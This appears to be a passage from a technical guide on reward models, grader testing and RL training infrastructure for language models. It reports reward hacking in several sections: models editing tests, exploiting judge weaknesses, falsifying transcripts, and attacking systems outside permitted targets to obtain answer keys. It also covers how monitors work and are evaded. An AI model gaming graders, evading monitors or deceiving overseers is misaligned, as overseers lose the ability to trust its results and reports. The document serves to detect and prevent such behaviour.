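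Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On this curve, going from 2,000 to 20,000 comparisons helps as much as going from 20,000 to about 270,000. The pattern held when added noise changed a third of the labels, but for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

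Aouad and colleagues enlarged their data sets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest set covered only two prompts. Their curve therefore combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts, and a team with one comparison per prompt may see a different curve. They also used a large reward model in place of people, and selected from answers generated in advance instead of training a language model. Their result suggests that returns diminish, but a team can't use it to calculate how many human labels to buy.

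Other work has extended or qualified the original curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Overoptimization therefore persists without a separate reward model, and correcting for length didn't remove it either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes that the best possible gain always grows with the square root of the KL divergence, and derives the gain from a related two-way measure instead. The two results agree when rewards follow a normal distribution.

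Combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation, because an answer is less likely to get an undeservedly high score from all of them than from one. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), this works better when the models were pretrained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning, but even separately pretrained models make some of the same mistakes.

### Refreshing the data

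As training changes the language model, old comparisons become less useful for judging its current answers. Suppose annotators compared clear answers about ankle injuries with rambling ones. The reward model learns to penalise rambling, and the language model learns to avoid it. If the new answers differ mainly in whether the advice about X-rays is correct, the old data may contain few comparisons that help the reward model rank them.

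*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that a production chat system's reward models predicted preferences in later batches of data with 55–60% accuracy for fixed conversations and 50–55% for interactive ones, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on a new batch improved after the developers added it to the training data. Noisy labels may explain part of the low scores, but a team that tested only on old comparisons would have missed the problem.

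The most direct remedy is to sample new answers from the current model, collect comparisons and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds would add the same amount, so each extra round would help less than the one before. This is a prediction from their formula, not an experimental result, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

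A cheaper option is to give more weight to the old comparisons whose answers most resemble the current model's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this at regular intervals during training and got better results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels. The method requires knowing how likely the original model was to produce each answer, and it can't supply comparisons of mistakes the original model never made.

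Data from other models sometimes improved DPO more than the model's own answers did in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), which concluded that quality and diversity also matter. A team can therefore start with a varied public data set and spend its annotation budget on the current model's answers. After each round, it should test the reward model on the newest comparisons before adding them to the training data. If the reward model is much less accurate on these than on older data, and the annotators still agree with each other as often as before, it needs retraining before the next round of reinforcement learning.

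## Testing a grader for exploitable errors

A team can find many of a grader's errors before training by submitting answers designed to fool it. The team will miss some, because the model produces far more answers during training than people can check. Training reinforces any wrong answer that the grader accepts, so the team has to keep testing throughout the run.

### Acceptance tests

The simplest tests use answers whose correct verdict the team already knows. The table gives examples for three tasks from earlier sections.

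| Submission | Adding the first 20 odd numbers | Fixing the duration library | Answering the ankle question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, so it should score well | 400, "400." and "four hundred" | The developer's fix, and one with a different design | A short answer and a long one that both explain when to get an X-ray |
| Empty, so it should fail | A blank space, or only an opening phrase | The unchanged code | A friendly reply with no advice |
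| Plausible but wrong, so it should fail | 361, 420 and 441 | Code that handles only "2h" | A confident claim that nothing is broken |

A full acceptance procedure has six steps:

1. Run the correct answers several times each. If a verdict changes between runs, the harness has a fault, such as a test that depends on timing.
2. Run the empty answers.
3. Run the plausible wrong answers, preferably real mistakes by the model that the team plans to train.
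4. Have a strong model attempt the task normally, then again with instructions to get a high score without doing the work.
5. Read the highest-scoring rollouts in full. A patch may look fine even though the model copied it from the web, which only the record of its commands would reveal.
6. Repair the grader, add every successful exploit to the wrong answers in step 3, and start again from step 1.

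The repeat in step 6 is needed because a rule that blocks an exploit may also reject correct answers. One founder told Barber and Denain that "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking".

Language models can do part of this review. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, describes an agent that explores a coding task's files, runs commands and judges whether the tests match the instructions. When the agent could also see the reference fix, its judgments had 76% precision and 87% recall against human labels. That is accurate enough to sort a large collection, but not to replace the other steps. Training on the tasks the agent approved raised a Qwen model's scores on two of three coding benchmarks and left the third about the same.

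### How many cases to check

Suppose people check 100 of a grader's verdicts and find no mistakes. The grader may still make some. If its true error rate is ε and the cases are a random sample, the chance of finding no mistakes in n cases is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of ε at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 cases the bound is 2.95%, which Zhu and Kang reported as 3% for their judge. A bound of 1% takes about 300 cases. On tasks with a 3% pass rate, the example grader in an earlier section needed a false positive rate of about 0.3% for 90% of its rewards to be correct. To confirm a rate that low, a team would have to test the grader on about 1,000 wrong answers and find that it rejected them all.

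Each mistake in the sample raises the bound:

| Mistakes found | 100 cases | 300 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

The team has to sample right and wrong answers separately, because false positives occur only on wrong answers and false negatives only on right ones. At a 3% pass rate, 300 random rollouts contain about nine right answers. If the grader accepts all nine, its false negative rate could still be as high as 28%.

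A sample also stops being useful as evidence once the team has used it to repair the grader, so Zhu and Kang's bound is based only on their last sample. The acceptance tests can reveal a weakness but can't bound how often it matters, because the answers in them aren't a random sample of what the model produces.

### Why the bound lapses during training

The bound applies only to the kind of outputs the team sampled. Training changes the outputs and favours those the grader wrongly accepts.

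Suppose one rollout in 10,000 contains a kind of wrong answer that the grader always accepts. A sample of 300 rollouts has only a 3% chance of including one. But a training step with 8,192 rollouts, as in *DAPO*, produces 0.8 on average, so the model will probably be rewarded for one within a few steps. If the other 15 rollouts in its group fail, that rollout's advantage is +3.87, the highest possible in a group of 16. If each later update raises the odds of such an answer by 10%, it will make up half of all rollouts after about 97 updates. The false positive rate will then be at least 50%, even though the grader hasn't changed.

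In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared patterned errors with random ones. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it interfere with the tests. A second grader, called a *monitor*, checked for cheating and reduced the reward when it detected any. Some monitors were real, such as a model judge. Others were artificial, made by taking the correct verdict and flipping it at random in a fixed share of cases.

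Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, because the model had learned to exploit the real monitors' weaknesses. For example, judges were slightly more likely to miss cheating when an explanation followed the code. Such explanations accompanied 5% of the cheating answers in runs without a monitor and 29% in runs with a judge. The mathematics verifier that came to accept gibberish failed for the same reason, as do over-optimised reward models.

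Wong and colleagues also compared four judges that had performed about equally well on a fixed test. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as its monitor solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B. These results come from one small model that answered without reasoning first, and a larger model might find weaknesses in the stronger judges too.

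### Monitoring a training run

During training, a team can regularly draw a random sample of rewarded rollouts and measure what share a more trustworthy grader rejects. This grader, which is too slow or expensive to use on every rollout, could be a person, a stronger model or a longer test suite.

Suppose the team rejects 8 of 200 sampled rollouts at the start of training. An increase to 24 of 200 later in training is unlikely to be chance, but an increase to 12 could easily be. A sample of this size can therefore reveal an exploit that is spreading, but not one that has just appeared. To catch exploits earlier, the team can also read rollouts that look unusual, as long as it leaves them out of these counts.

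The trusted grader shouldn't contribute to the reward, or the model may learn to exploit it as well. It should also work differently from the main grader. In one set of runs by Wong and colleagues, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges that weren't. If a second model judge agrees with the first, the same exploit may have worked on both. Running the code or asking a person gives more independent evidence.

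A sudden jump in reward is another warning sign, especially if scores on other tasks don't move. The reward jumped this way in the mathematics run that ended in gibberish, as did a benchmark score at Poolside when its model began finding leaked solutions. But a jump can also mean the model has quickly learned a real skill, so the team should compare rollouts from before and after it. Changes in output length are worth checking too. When the Qwen team graded web pages with judges that saw only screenshots and source code, its model wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. This didn't happen with a judge that saw recordings of the page in use.

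Monitoring can also cover how the model reached its answer. For coding tasks, the Qwen team logged each rollout's commands, network connections and edits, compared them with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduced the reward if any matched. After each stage of training, another agent reviewed rollouts that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team added recurring new tricks to the list. The table shows the trained models' averages on three coding benchmarks. The first row is the sum of the other two.

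| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The model trained with the monitor solved far more tasks without suspicious behaviour, but a team that looked only at test results would have chosen the one trained without it. However, the Qwen team used the same monitor to penalise cheating and to measure it, so any trick missing from the monitor's list counts as honest work. Someone would have to review the rollouts independently to find out how much of the 60.5% is genuine.

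Attempts to cheat often fail. In an earlier analysis by the Qwen team, the model tampered with the evaluation software in 8% of rollouts. Only 41% of those rollouts passed, compared with 60% overall. The pass rate may be low partly because models try this when they are already stuck. The model looked up a published solution less often, but 72% of those rollouts passed. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which presents a low-cost monitor for code generation, argues that training should discourage failed attempts as well as successful ones.

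Penalties have to be large enough to deter cheating, but large ones increase the pressure to evade the monitor. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, small penalties didn't stop the cheating. With the largest penalties, scaled to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning may also lead it to hide its intentions and continue to cheat, according to evidence cited in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advocacy and research organisation. It is therefore safer to read the reasoning for signs of cheating and leave it out of the reward.

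When monitoring reveals an exploit, repairing the grader may not be enough, because the model has already learned the behaviour. The team can resume training with the repaired grader from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Training reinforces cheating most on tasks where honest attempts fail, because a rollout that cheats may then be the only one in its group to receive a reward. Wong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all runs on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on a set with easier ones.

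*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating with tasks that have no honest solution. It takes tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and uses Claude Sonnet 4 to change the tests so that they contradict the instructions. In the *one-off* version, a test expects one wrong value, such as 5 where the instructions imply 4. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require both 4 and 5.

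The prompt told models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were flawed. Models could see and edit the tests, and had up to ten submissions. Passing an impossible task meant that the model had gone against the instructions, for example by editing a test or writing code that recognised the tested case. Zhong and colleagues checked the changed SWE-bench tasks with the original fix and with an empty patch. Both should fail on an impossible task, so the team removed any task where either passed, which was 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. It also dropped tasks whose original fix failed in its setup, which left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version.

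GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rates also depended on the setup:

| Change | Conflicting tasks from | Model | Cheating rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
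| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero for the models tested, but it also lowered their scores on the original tasks.

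These rates don't show that the models meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI's audit found that many SWE-bench Verified tests require details that the prompt leaves out, so a model might reasonably treat the tests as the better guide to what the user wants. Giving models the option to stop also sharply reduced cheating, which suggests that some cheating happens because a model has no acceptable way to report a broken task. A team can provide a way to do so, but if it rewards every report, the model may learn to call hard tasks broken.

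Because a model can pass an impossible task only by breaking the instructions, these tasks are also useful for testing monitors. As monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. They missed some cases where the cheating model gave a plausible excuse, such as keeping the code compatible with older versions.

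All the models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025 or earlier, but Rogero collects newer results from other tests. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks, and that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on METR's own software tasks. These rates aren't comparable with those in ImpossibleBench because the tasks differ. The studies Rogero reviews conflict on whether more capable models cheat more often.

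A team can make impossible versions of a few dozen of its own tasks and test each checkpoint on them. A rising pass rate is a clear sign that the model is learning to cheat. These tasks must stay out of training, because only rollouts that cheated would earn a reward.

Tasks can also be impossible by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

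The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got their results, and some looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A team that relies on transcripts for monitoring should therefore record commands somewhere the model can't reach. METR's investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, so their account may be incomplete.

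### What else a model learns from cheating

A model that learns to exploit graders may also start to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) by training a model in environments from its own production training. Wong and colleagues note that they had to prime the model to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often cheating would arise without priming.

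According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat greatly increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable, worked better. A model that cheats is then still following instructions, so it doesn't learn to break them. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and other work has found gaps in the method. Anthropic's researchers recommend it only alongside other protections.

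In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied the effect outside a company's production training. They have published their code, data and model checkpoints, so others can examine the effect directly.

A later Anthropic experiment used many more faulty graders. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked systems outside the permitted targets to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. The trained model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader and no way to score highly by misbehaving.

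An ordinary check of a model's behaviour could therefore miss the problem, so a team should include tests in which the model can see the grader and has an opportunity to cheat. Qi and colleagues deliberately chose exploitable environments and did little to prevent cheating, so their results don't show how a model would turn out after a normal training run. They consider reward hacking a plausible risk factor in the recent security incidents but haven't shown that it caused them.

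In a 2026 statement on incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added to these checks a faulty security task with no permitted solution, and has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage such behaviour.

Anthropic also looks for cheating in its training runs. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card (a document describing the model's abilities and risks), the company used summarising tools to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. The notes also describe a model that reran the same code many times to get a lucky measurement. A grader can prevent this by taking several measurements itself and averaging them.

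## Running graders at training scale

A grader that passes every test on one machine can still return wrong grades in a training run, where hundreds of copies run at once and some machines stall, crash or run out of memory. A team needs enough machines to grade outputs as fast as the model produces them, and it has to prevent machine failures from affecting the model's rewards.

### One training step

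Suppose a training step covers 64 coding tasks, such as the bug in the duration library, with 16 rollouts of each. The work passes through six parts:

1. The *task store* holds each task's prompt, container image, tests and limits. It has to supply the same version of a task to all 16 rollouts.
2. The *rollout workers* run the current model, pass its commands to a sandbox and return the output.
3. Each *sandbox* is a container or virtual machine with its own copy of the environment. Nothing the model does in one sandbox may affect another, and every rollout has to start from the same clean state.
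4. The *grader service* applies the finished patch to a clean copy and runs the tests. The same patch should always get the same verdict, and the service has to stop tests that never finish.
5. The *reward log* records the score, the grader's version and any fault in the machines.
6. The *trainer* uses the scores to update the model and sends the new weights to the rollout workers.

NeMo Gym, an open library, divides the work similarly. One server runs the rollout, a second passes requests to the model, and a third supplies the tools and the reward. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym Integration*, rollouts finish in no fixed order, so each one has a row number. In asynchronous training, the software releases a group once all its rollouts have arrived, and after an interruption it can retry without adding the same group twice.

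Isolation has to cover the network too. By default, the server through which NeMo Gym reaches the model listens on all its machine's network interfaces and requires no credentials. A sandbox on the same network might be able to use the model without going through the harness, unless the team turns on the option to require a key. Tensorlake, which sells sandboxes, enforces its network rules outside the sandbox's virtual machine, where the model's code should be unable to change them.

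Each stage also needs its own time limit. If one 30-minute limit covers everything and the model uses 29 minutes, a three-minute test suite can't finish, and a good patch may count as a failure. *Orchard* (2026) describes an open framework with separate limits and retries for starting the sandbox, generating text, running commands, shutting down and computing the reward.

### How many sandboxes a step needs

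If the test suite takes three minutes, grading alone takes 3,072 minutes of sandbox time for 1,024 rollouts, or about 51 hours. With 256 sandboxes running in parallel, grading takes four rounds of three minutes, or 12 minutes.

Sandbox start-up adds to the grading time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, estimates that resetting a sandbox takes seconds to minutes. One extra minute per sandbox would lengthen the grading from 12 minutes to 16. When NVIDIA trained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), unpacking a container image took two to three minutes and caused further failures, until engineers eliminated almost all of the wait by preparing images in advance. Individual commands add less time. At Orchard's 0.28 seconds per command, 50 commands add 14 seconds to a rollout.

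### Slow rollouts and stale data

Suppose the workers can run all 1,024 rollouts at once, and 95% take 10 minutes while the rest take 40. In synchronous training, the trainer waits for the last one, so a step takes 40 minutes for the rollouts, three for the last tests and five for the update, or 48 in total. The trainer's accelerators (the chips, usually GPUs, that do the computation) work for only five of those minutes. The workers' accelerators are also underused, because the average rollout takes only 11.5 minutes.

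In asynchronous training, the workers start a new rollout whenever a slot is free, and the trainer takes a batch whenever enough groups are complete. The workers in the example would finish 1,024 rollouts about every 11.5 minutes, roughly four times as often as before. The 256 sandboxes need 12 minutes per batch, so their queue would keep growing. The team would need about 270 sandboxes to keep up.

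The extra speed makes the data staler. The trainer updates the model about three times during a 40-minute rollout, so by the end, the weights that started the rollout are about three versions old. The other rollouts in its group have to wait for it. If 5% of rollouts are slow, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one slow rollout. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures staleness from generating a rollout separately from staleness from waiting afterwards. A slow grader adds to the wait, so it can make the data staler even when no accelerator is idle.

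According to *ReFlow* (2026), a small amount of staleness isn't enough to hide the delay from the slowest rollouts, and a large amount makes training unstable. *DORA* (2026) reports that some systems start extra rollouts and drop those still running once enough have finished, while others interrupt long rollouts at each update and continue them with the new weights. Dropping slow rollouts is simple, but it removes long attempts the model may need to learn from. *DORA* itself keeps several versions of the model running at once.

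After a weight update, Upstage, a South Korean company, continues interrupted rollouts with the new weights. According to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the system records which version of the model wrote each token. A rollout enters training only if a large enough share of its tokens is recent, and the older tokens don't count towards the update. Upstage warns that short rollouts finish first, so the first batches could teach the model a false link between length and reward. Its system therefore generates several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update and fills each batch from the whole range of lengths.

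### How a machine fault becomes a false grade

If the harness reports only a zero, nobody can tell a crashed container from a wrong answer.

| Fault | How it causes a false grade | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An overloaded machine takes so long to load the container that the model has no time left | Time the start-up separately |
| Too little memory | The system stops the container in the middle of a test | Record why the container stopped |
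| Flaky test | A test passes or fails at random on the same code | Run the reference solution many times before training |
| Network failure | A library doesn't install, or a model judge doesn't reply | Retry, then mark the rollout as ungraded |
| Truncated output | The model runs out of tokens before it submits a working patch | Grade the files as they stand |

Sandbox faults can be common. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes considerable effort to stop repeated crashes by adjusting the training algorithm. A later audit of a sample of early rollouts found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. If the failures were independent, 94% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain an affected one, although not every failure changes a verdict. Some sandboxes had also started with the wrong environment variables, which led verifiers to return wrong results.

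Giving no reward to truncated attempts can penalize correct work. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a coding model got no reward if it was cut off before submitting its patch. When the researchers later tested these unsubmitted patches, about 24.3% fixed the issue. The incorrect zeros helped drive the average reward down until training collapsed. Testing the patch at the cutoff would avoid these errors but weaken the incentive to finish on time.

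A fault can also produce a false positive if the harness treats the absence of an error message as a pass. The system in *iCoder-27B* (2026) rewards a hardware design only if the test program explicitly reports success.

Faults during a rollout can mislead the model as well as the grader. In an example from *Belayer* (2026), a model misdiagnosed an infrastructure failure as a memory problem in the task, changed its next action and missed the real bug. Even a perfect grader would then score an attempt that the failure had compromised. To resume such a rollout fairly, the system must restore the files, the running programs and the model's conversation to the same point.

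### Anthropic's test of resource limits

Memory limits can change scores even when every machine works as intended. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster stopped any container that exceeded its allocation, while the leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed theirs briefly.

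Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | About +2 points, within noise |
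| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, so the first increase mainly made the benchmark more stable. Removing the limit reduced errors by only 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 more points, because the model could now use methods that need more memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python libraries. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, and only a model that writes the mathematical code itself can succeed.

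The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the container stops, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the settings match.

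Time limits can have a larger effect. *Turn Eval Results Into a Better Model*, a hamel.dev note on a talk by two people from Prime Intellect, gives an example where multiplying the time limits on Terminal-Bench 2 by five raised the score from 46.3% to 60.97%. One example can't show how much of the gain came from making up for slow machines and how much from giving the model more time to work.

These experiments measured scores, not the effect on training. But the limits determine which methods earn a reward, so training with little memory rewards economical ones. A team should choose limits that resemble the conditions of actual use and keep them fixed throughout the run.

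### Keeping faults out of the update

Before computing the group's mean score, the training code should drop any rollout that failed because of an infrastructure fault. Suppose three of four rollouts pass and the fourth sandbox crashes. If the crash counts as zero, each passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.58. The passing rollouts keep that advantage if the code excludes the crashed rollout only from the update, even though the group contains no failed attempt to compare them with. If the code drops the crashed rollout first, the other three scores are equal and the task has no effect on the update. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) recommends this order, and *Maco-RL* (2026) excludes infrastructure failures from both the comparison and the update.

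Removing invalid rollouts leaves the group smaller than planned. If more than half of the rollouts are valid, Upstage copies some of the valid ones to restore the group's original size. Otherwise, it discards the group. Copying keeps the batches uniform but adds no information and gives some rollouts extra weight. The *iCoder-27B* system avoids copies by dividing the update by the number of valid rollouts.

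A team can't exclude every crash from scoring, because the model's own code can cause one. If crashes carried no penalty, a model could avoid a bad score by filling the memory whenever it was about to fail. *Explore More, Drift Less* therefore counts infinite loops and a rollout's own excessive memory use as failures, and excludes only faults from outside the rollout. The *iCoder-27B* system retries after any infrastructure error on a closed list and counts every other execution error against the model. An infrastructure fault missing from the list will cause a false negative, but the model can't gain by causing a new kind of crash.

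The team should also watch how often each fault occurs. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system of research agents whose evaluator couldn't process a larger batch within its 600-second limit. Eleven attempts in a row failed before a person intervened. An alarm after the second or third identical error would have prevented most of these failures. Text generation needs monitoring as well as the sandboxes, since 56% of the software failures in the Nemotron 3 Ultra system came from text generation and 36% from sandboxes and tool calls.

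### Open tools and what they standardise

Several open tools provide parts of this system. Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, standardises the files that make up a task. OpenEnv standardises the messages between a model and an environment. Prime Intellect's verifiers library defines tasks and rewards in Python, and the company's *Environment Hub* uses the library's terms and offers ready-made collections. NeMo Gym standardises the servers that run rollouts. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is mainly for evaluations, not training.

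| Tool | What a task consists of | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor | A folder with instructions, a container, a solution and tests | A number that the test script writes to a file |
| OpenEnv | A server that accepts actions and can reset itself | The server's replies |
| verifiers | A row of data with Python code for tools and rewards | The Python code |
| NeMo Gym | A data record and a server with the tools | The same server |
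| Inspect | A dataset, a solver that produces answers and a scorer | The scorer |

These formats don't fit together without extra software. A Harbor test script runs in a container and writes the score to a file, while an OpenEnv environment responds to the step, reset and state calls described in OpenEnv's *Concepts*. Barber and Denain noted that environments on Prime Intellect's hub didn't rely on Docker, the usual software for running containers. Some connections exist. The verifiers library, for example, now supports tasks based on Harbor's format. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym Documentation*, NeMo Gym works with several training programs besides NVIDIA's own. But when a team uses it with NVIDIA's trainer, both must run the same versions of Python and Ray, the software that distributes work across the cluster. OpenEnv's governing committee includes NVIDIA, Prime Intellect and Hugging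 Face, which may help the formats converge.

A converted task can behave differently from the original if its packages, limits or instructions have changed. Harbor's instructions for converting a benchmark call for running the same model and agent several times on both versions. If the model solves a few tasks only in the original and a few others only in the converted version, the differences are likely due to chance, but if nearly all such tasks are solved in the same version, the conversion has probably changed something. The instructions also require people to fix crashes and timeouts before comparing scores, because "a failed run should not be treated as a low score".

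Harbor's format is a sensible default for coding tasks because a folder with a test script doesn't depend on any one trainer. OpenEnv fits simulated applications better, where the model acts many times on a changing state.

### Model judges and caching

Model judges also need compute. Suppose the 1,024 rollouts are 1,000-token answers to open-ended questions, and the judge's instructions, the question and a ten-item rubric add 2,000 tokens to each. The judge processes about 3.1 million tokens per step if it grades each answer in one request, and about 31 million if it grades each rubric item in a separate request that repeats the whole text.

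Part of this work is repeated, but software that runs language models can usually reuse its computation when several prompts begin with the same text. If the 2,000 shared tokens come first, the judge processes them only once for each of the 64 tasks, and the total falls from 3.1 million tokens to about 1.2 million. A team can also use the judge less often by checking simple requirements, such as a file format, with rules. Upstage sends each criterion in its office tasks either to a rule-based checker or to a model judge.

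The grader service can also store its verdicts and reuse one when the same answer comes back. This avoids many grader calls on short mathematics answers, since many rollouts may reach the same final answer, such as 400, but almost none on essays. However, if a judge wrongly accepts a certain answer one time in ten and the service stores that verdict, every later copy of the answer will earn a reward, turning an occasional mistake into a consistent pattern that the model can learn. Storing verdicts is therefore safest for graders that always give the same verdict on the same answer.

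### Changing a grader and re-grading old rollouts

When a team fixes a grader during a run, the average reward may jump or fall even though the model being trained hasn't changed. Each entry in the reward log should identify the exact tests, container image and harness used to produce the score, and for a model judge, also the judge's model, prompt and settings. Stored verdicts need the same information, or the service will keep returning verdicts from the faulty version.

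Saving the exact version of every installed package, not just the main library, avoids unexpected differences between installs. For example, *verifiers 0.4.1* (Brown, 2026) requires version 0.8.0 or later of the answer checker Math-Verify, so two teams that install the same release of verifiers months apart may get different checkers. The verifiers library itself had six regular releases between 10 July and 3 November 2026.

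The team can find out what a grader repair changed by running the new grader on old rollouts. Inspect, for example, can apply a new scorer to a saved log without running the model again. The stored record has to contain everything the grader needs. NVIDIA's *Rollout Collection* describes a record with the input, the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and the final response. That would be enough to regrade an essay, but a coding task also needs the patch, and an office task needs the final state of the application.

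Re-grading everything is often too slow. In the coding example, 100 steps contain 102,400 rollouts, which 256 sandboxes would take 20 hours to re-grade. Re-grading a random sample of 1,000 takes about 12 minutes and is enough to estimate roughly how many verdicts changed. If the repair only made the tests stricter, the team needs to sample only rollouts that the old version accepted, since the others would still fail.

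Regrading old rollouts can correct their recorded scores and clean up a set of SFT examples, but it can't undo updates the trainer has already made. The team also has to avoid mixing grader versions within a group. In asynchronous training, some of a group's rollouts may already have grades from the old version when the new one is deployed. If the new tests are stricter, later rollouts will score lower than equally good earlier ones, and GRPO will update the model as if they were worse. The team can prevent this by finishing open groups with the old grader or by regrading all their rollouts with the new one.

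## Deciding whether a new checkpoint is better

When a training run produces a new checkpoint, the team has to decide whether to keep it, train it further or release it. The training reward isn't enough to decide this, because the checkpoint was trained to score well on it. The team needs tests that weren't used as rewards in training, enough questions to distinguish a real gain from luck, and people who look for faults the tests don't cover.

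### Rising reward, falling scores

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In its reinforcement learning runs, verifiers rewarded correct math answers and responses that followed checkable instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The reward rose steadily, but when the developers weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 87.6% for the released version, but did worse on other benchmarks.

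Average reward can mislead even without reward hacking. Suppose the training code discards groups of responses that all receive the same reward, as *DAPO* does, and the team averages the rewards of the rest. Tasks drop out of the average as the model masters them, so the average may stay flat while the model improves.

Teams therefore use several separate measurements:

| Measurement | When | What it helps to decide |
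|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | Every 50 to 100 steps | Whether to continue the run or return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Development suite | After each run | Which data, settings and checkpoint to keep |
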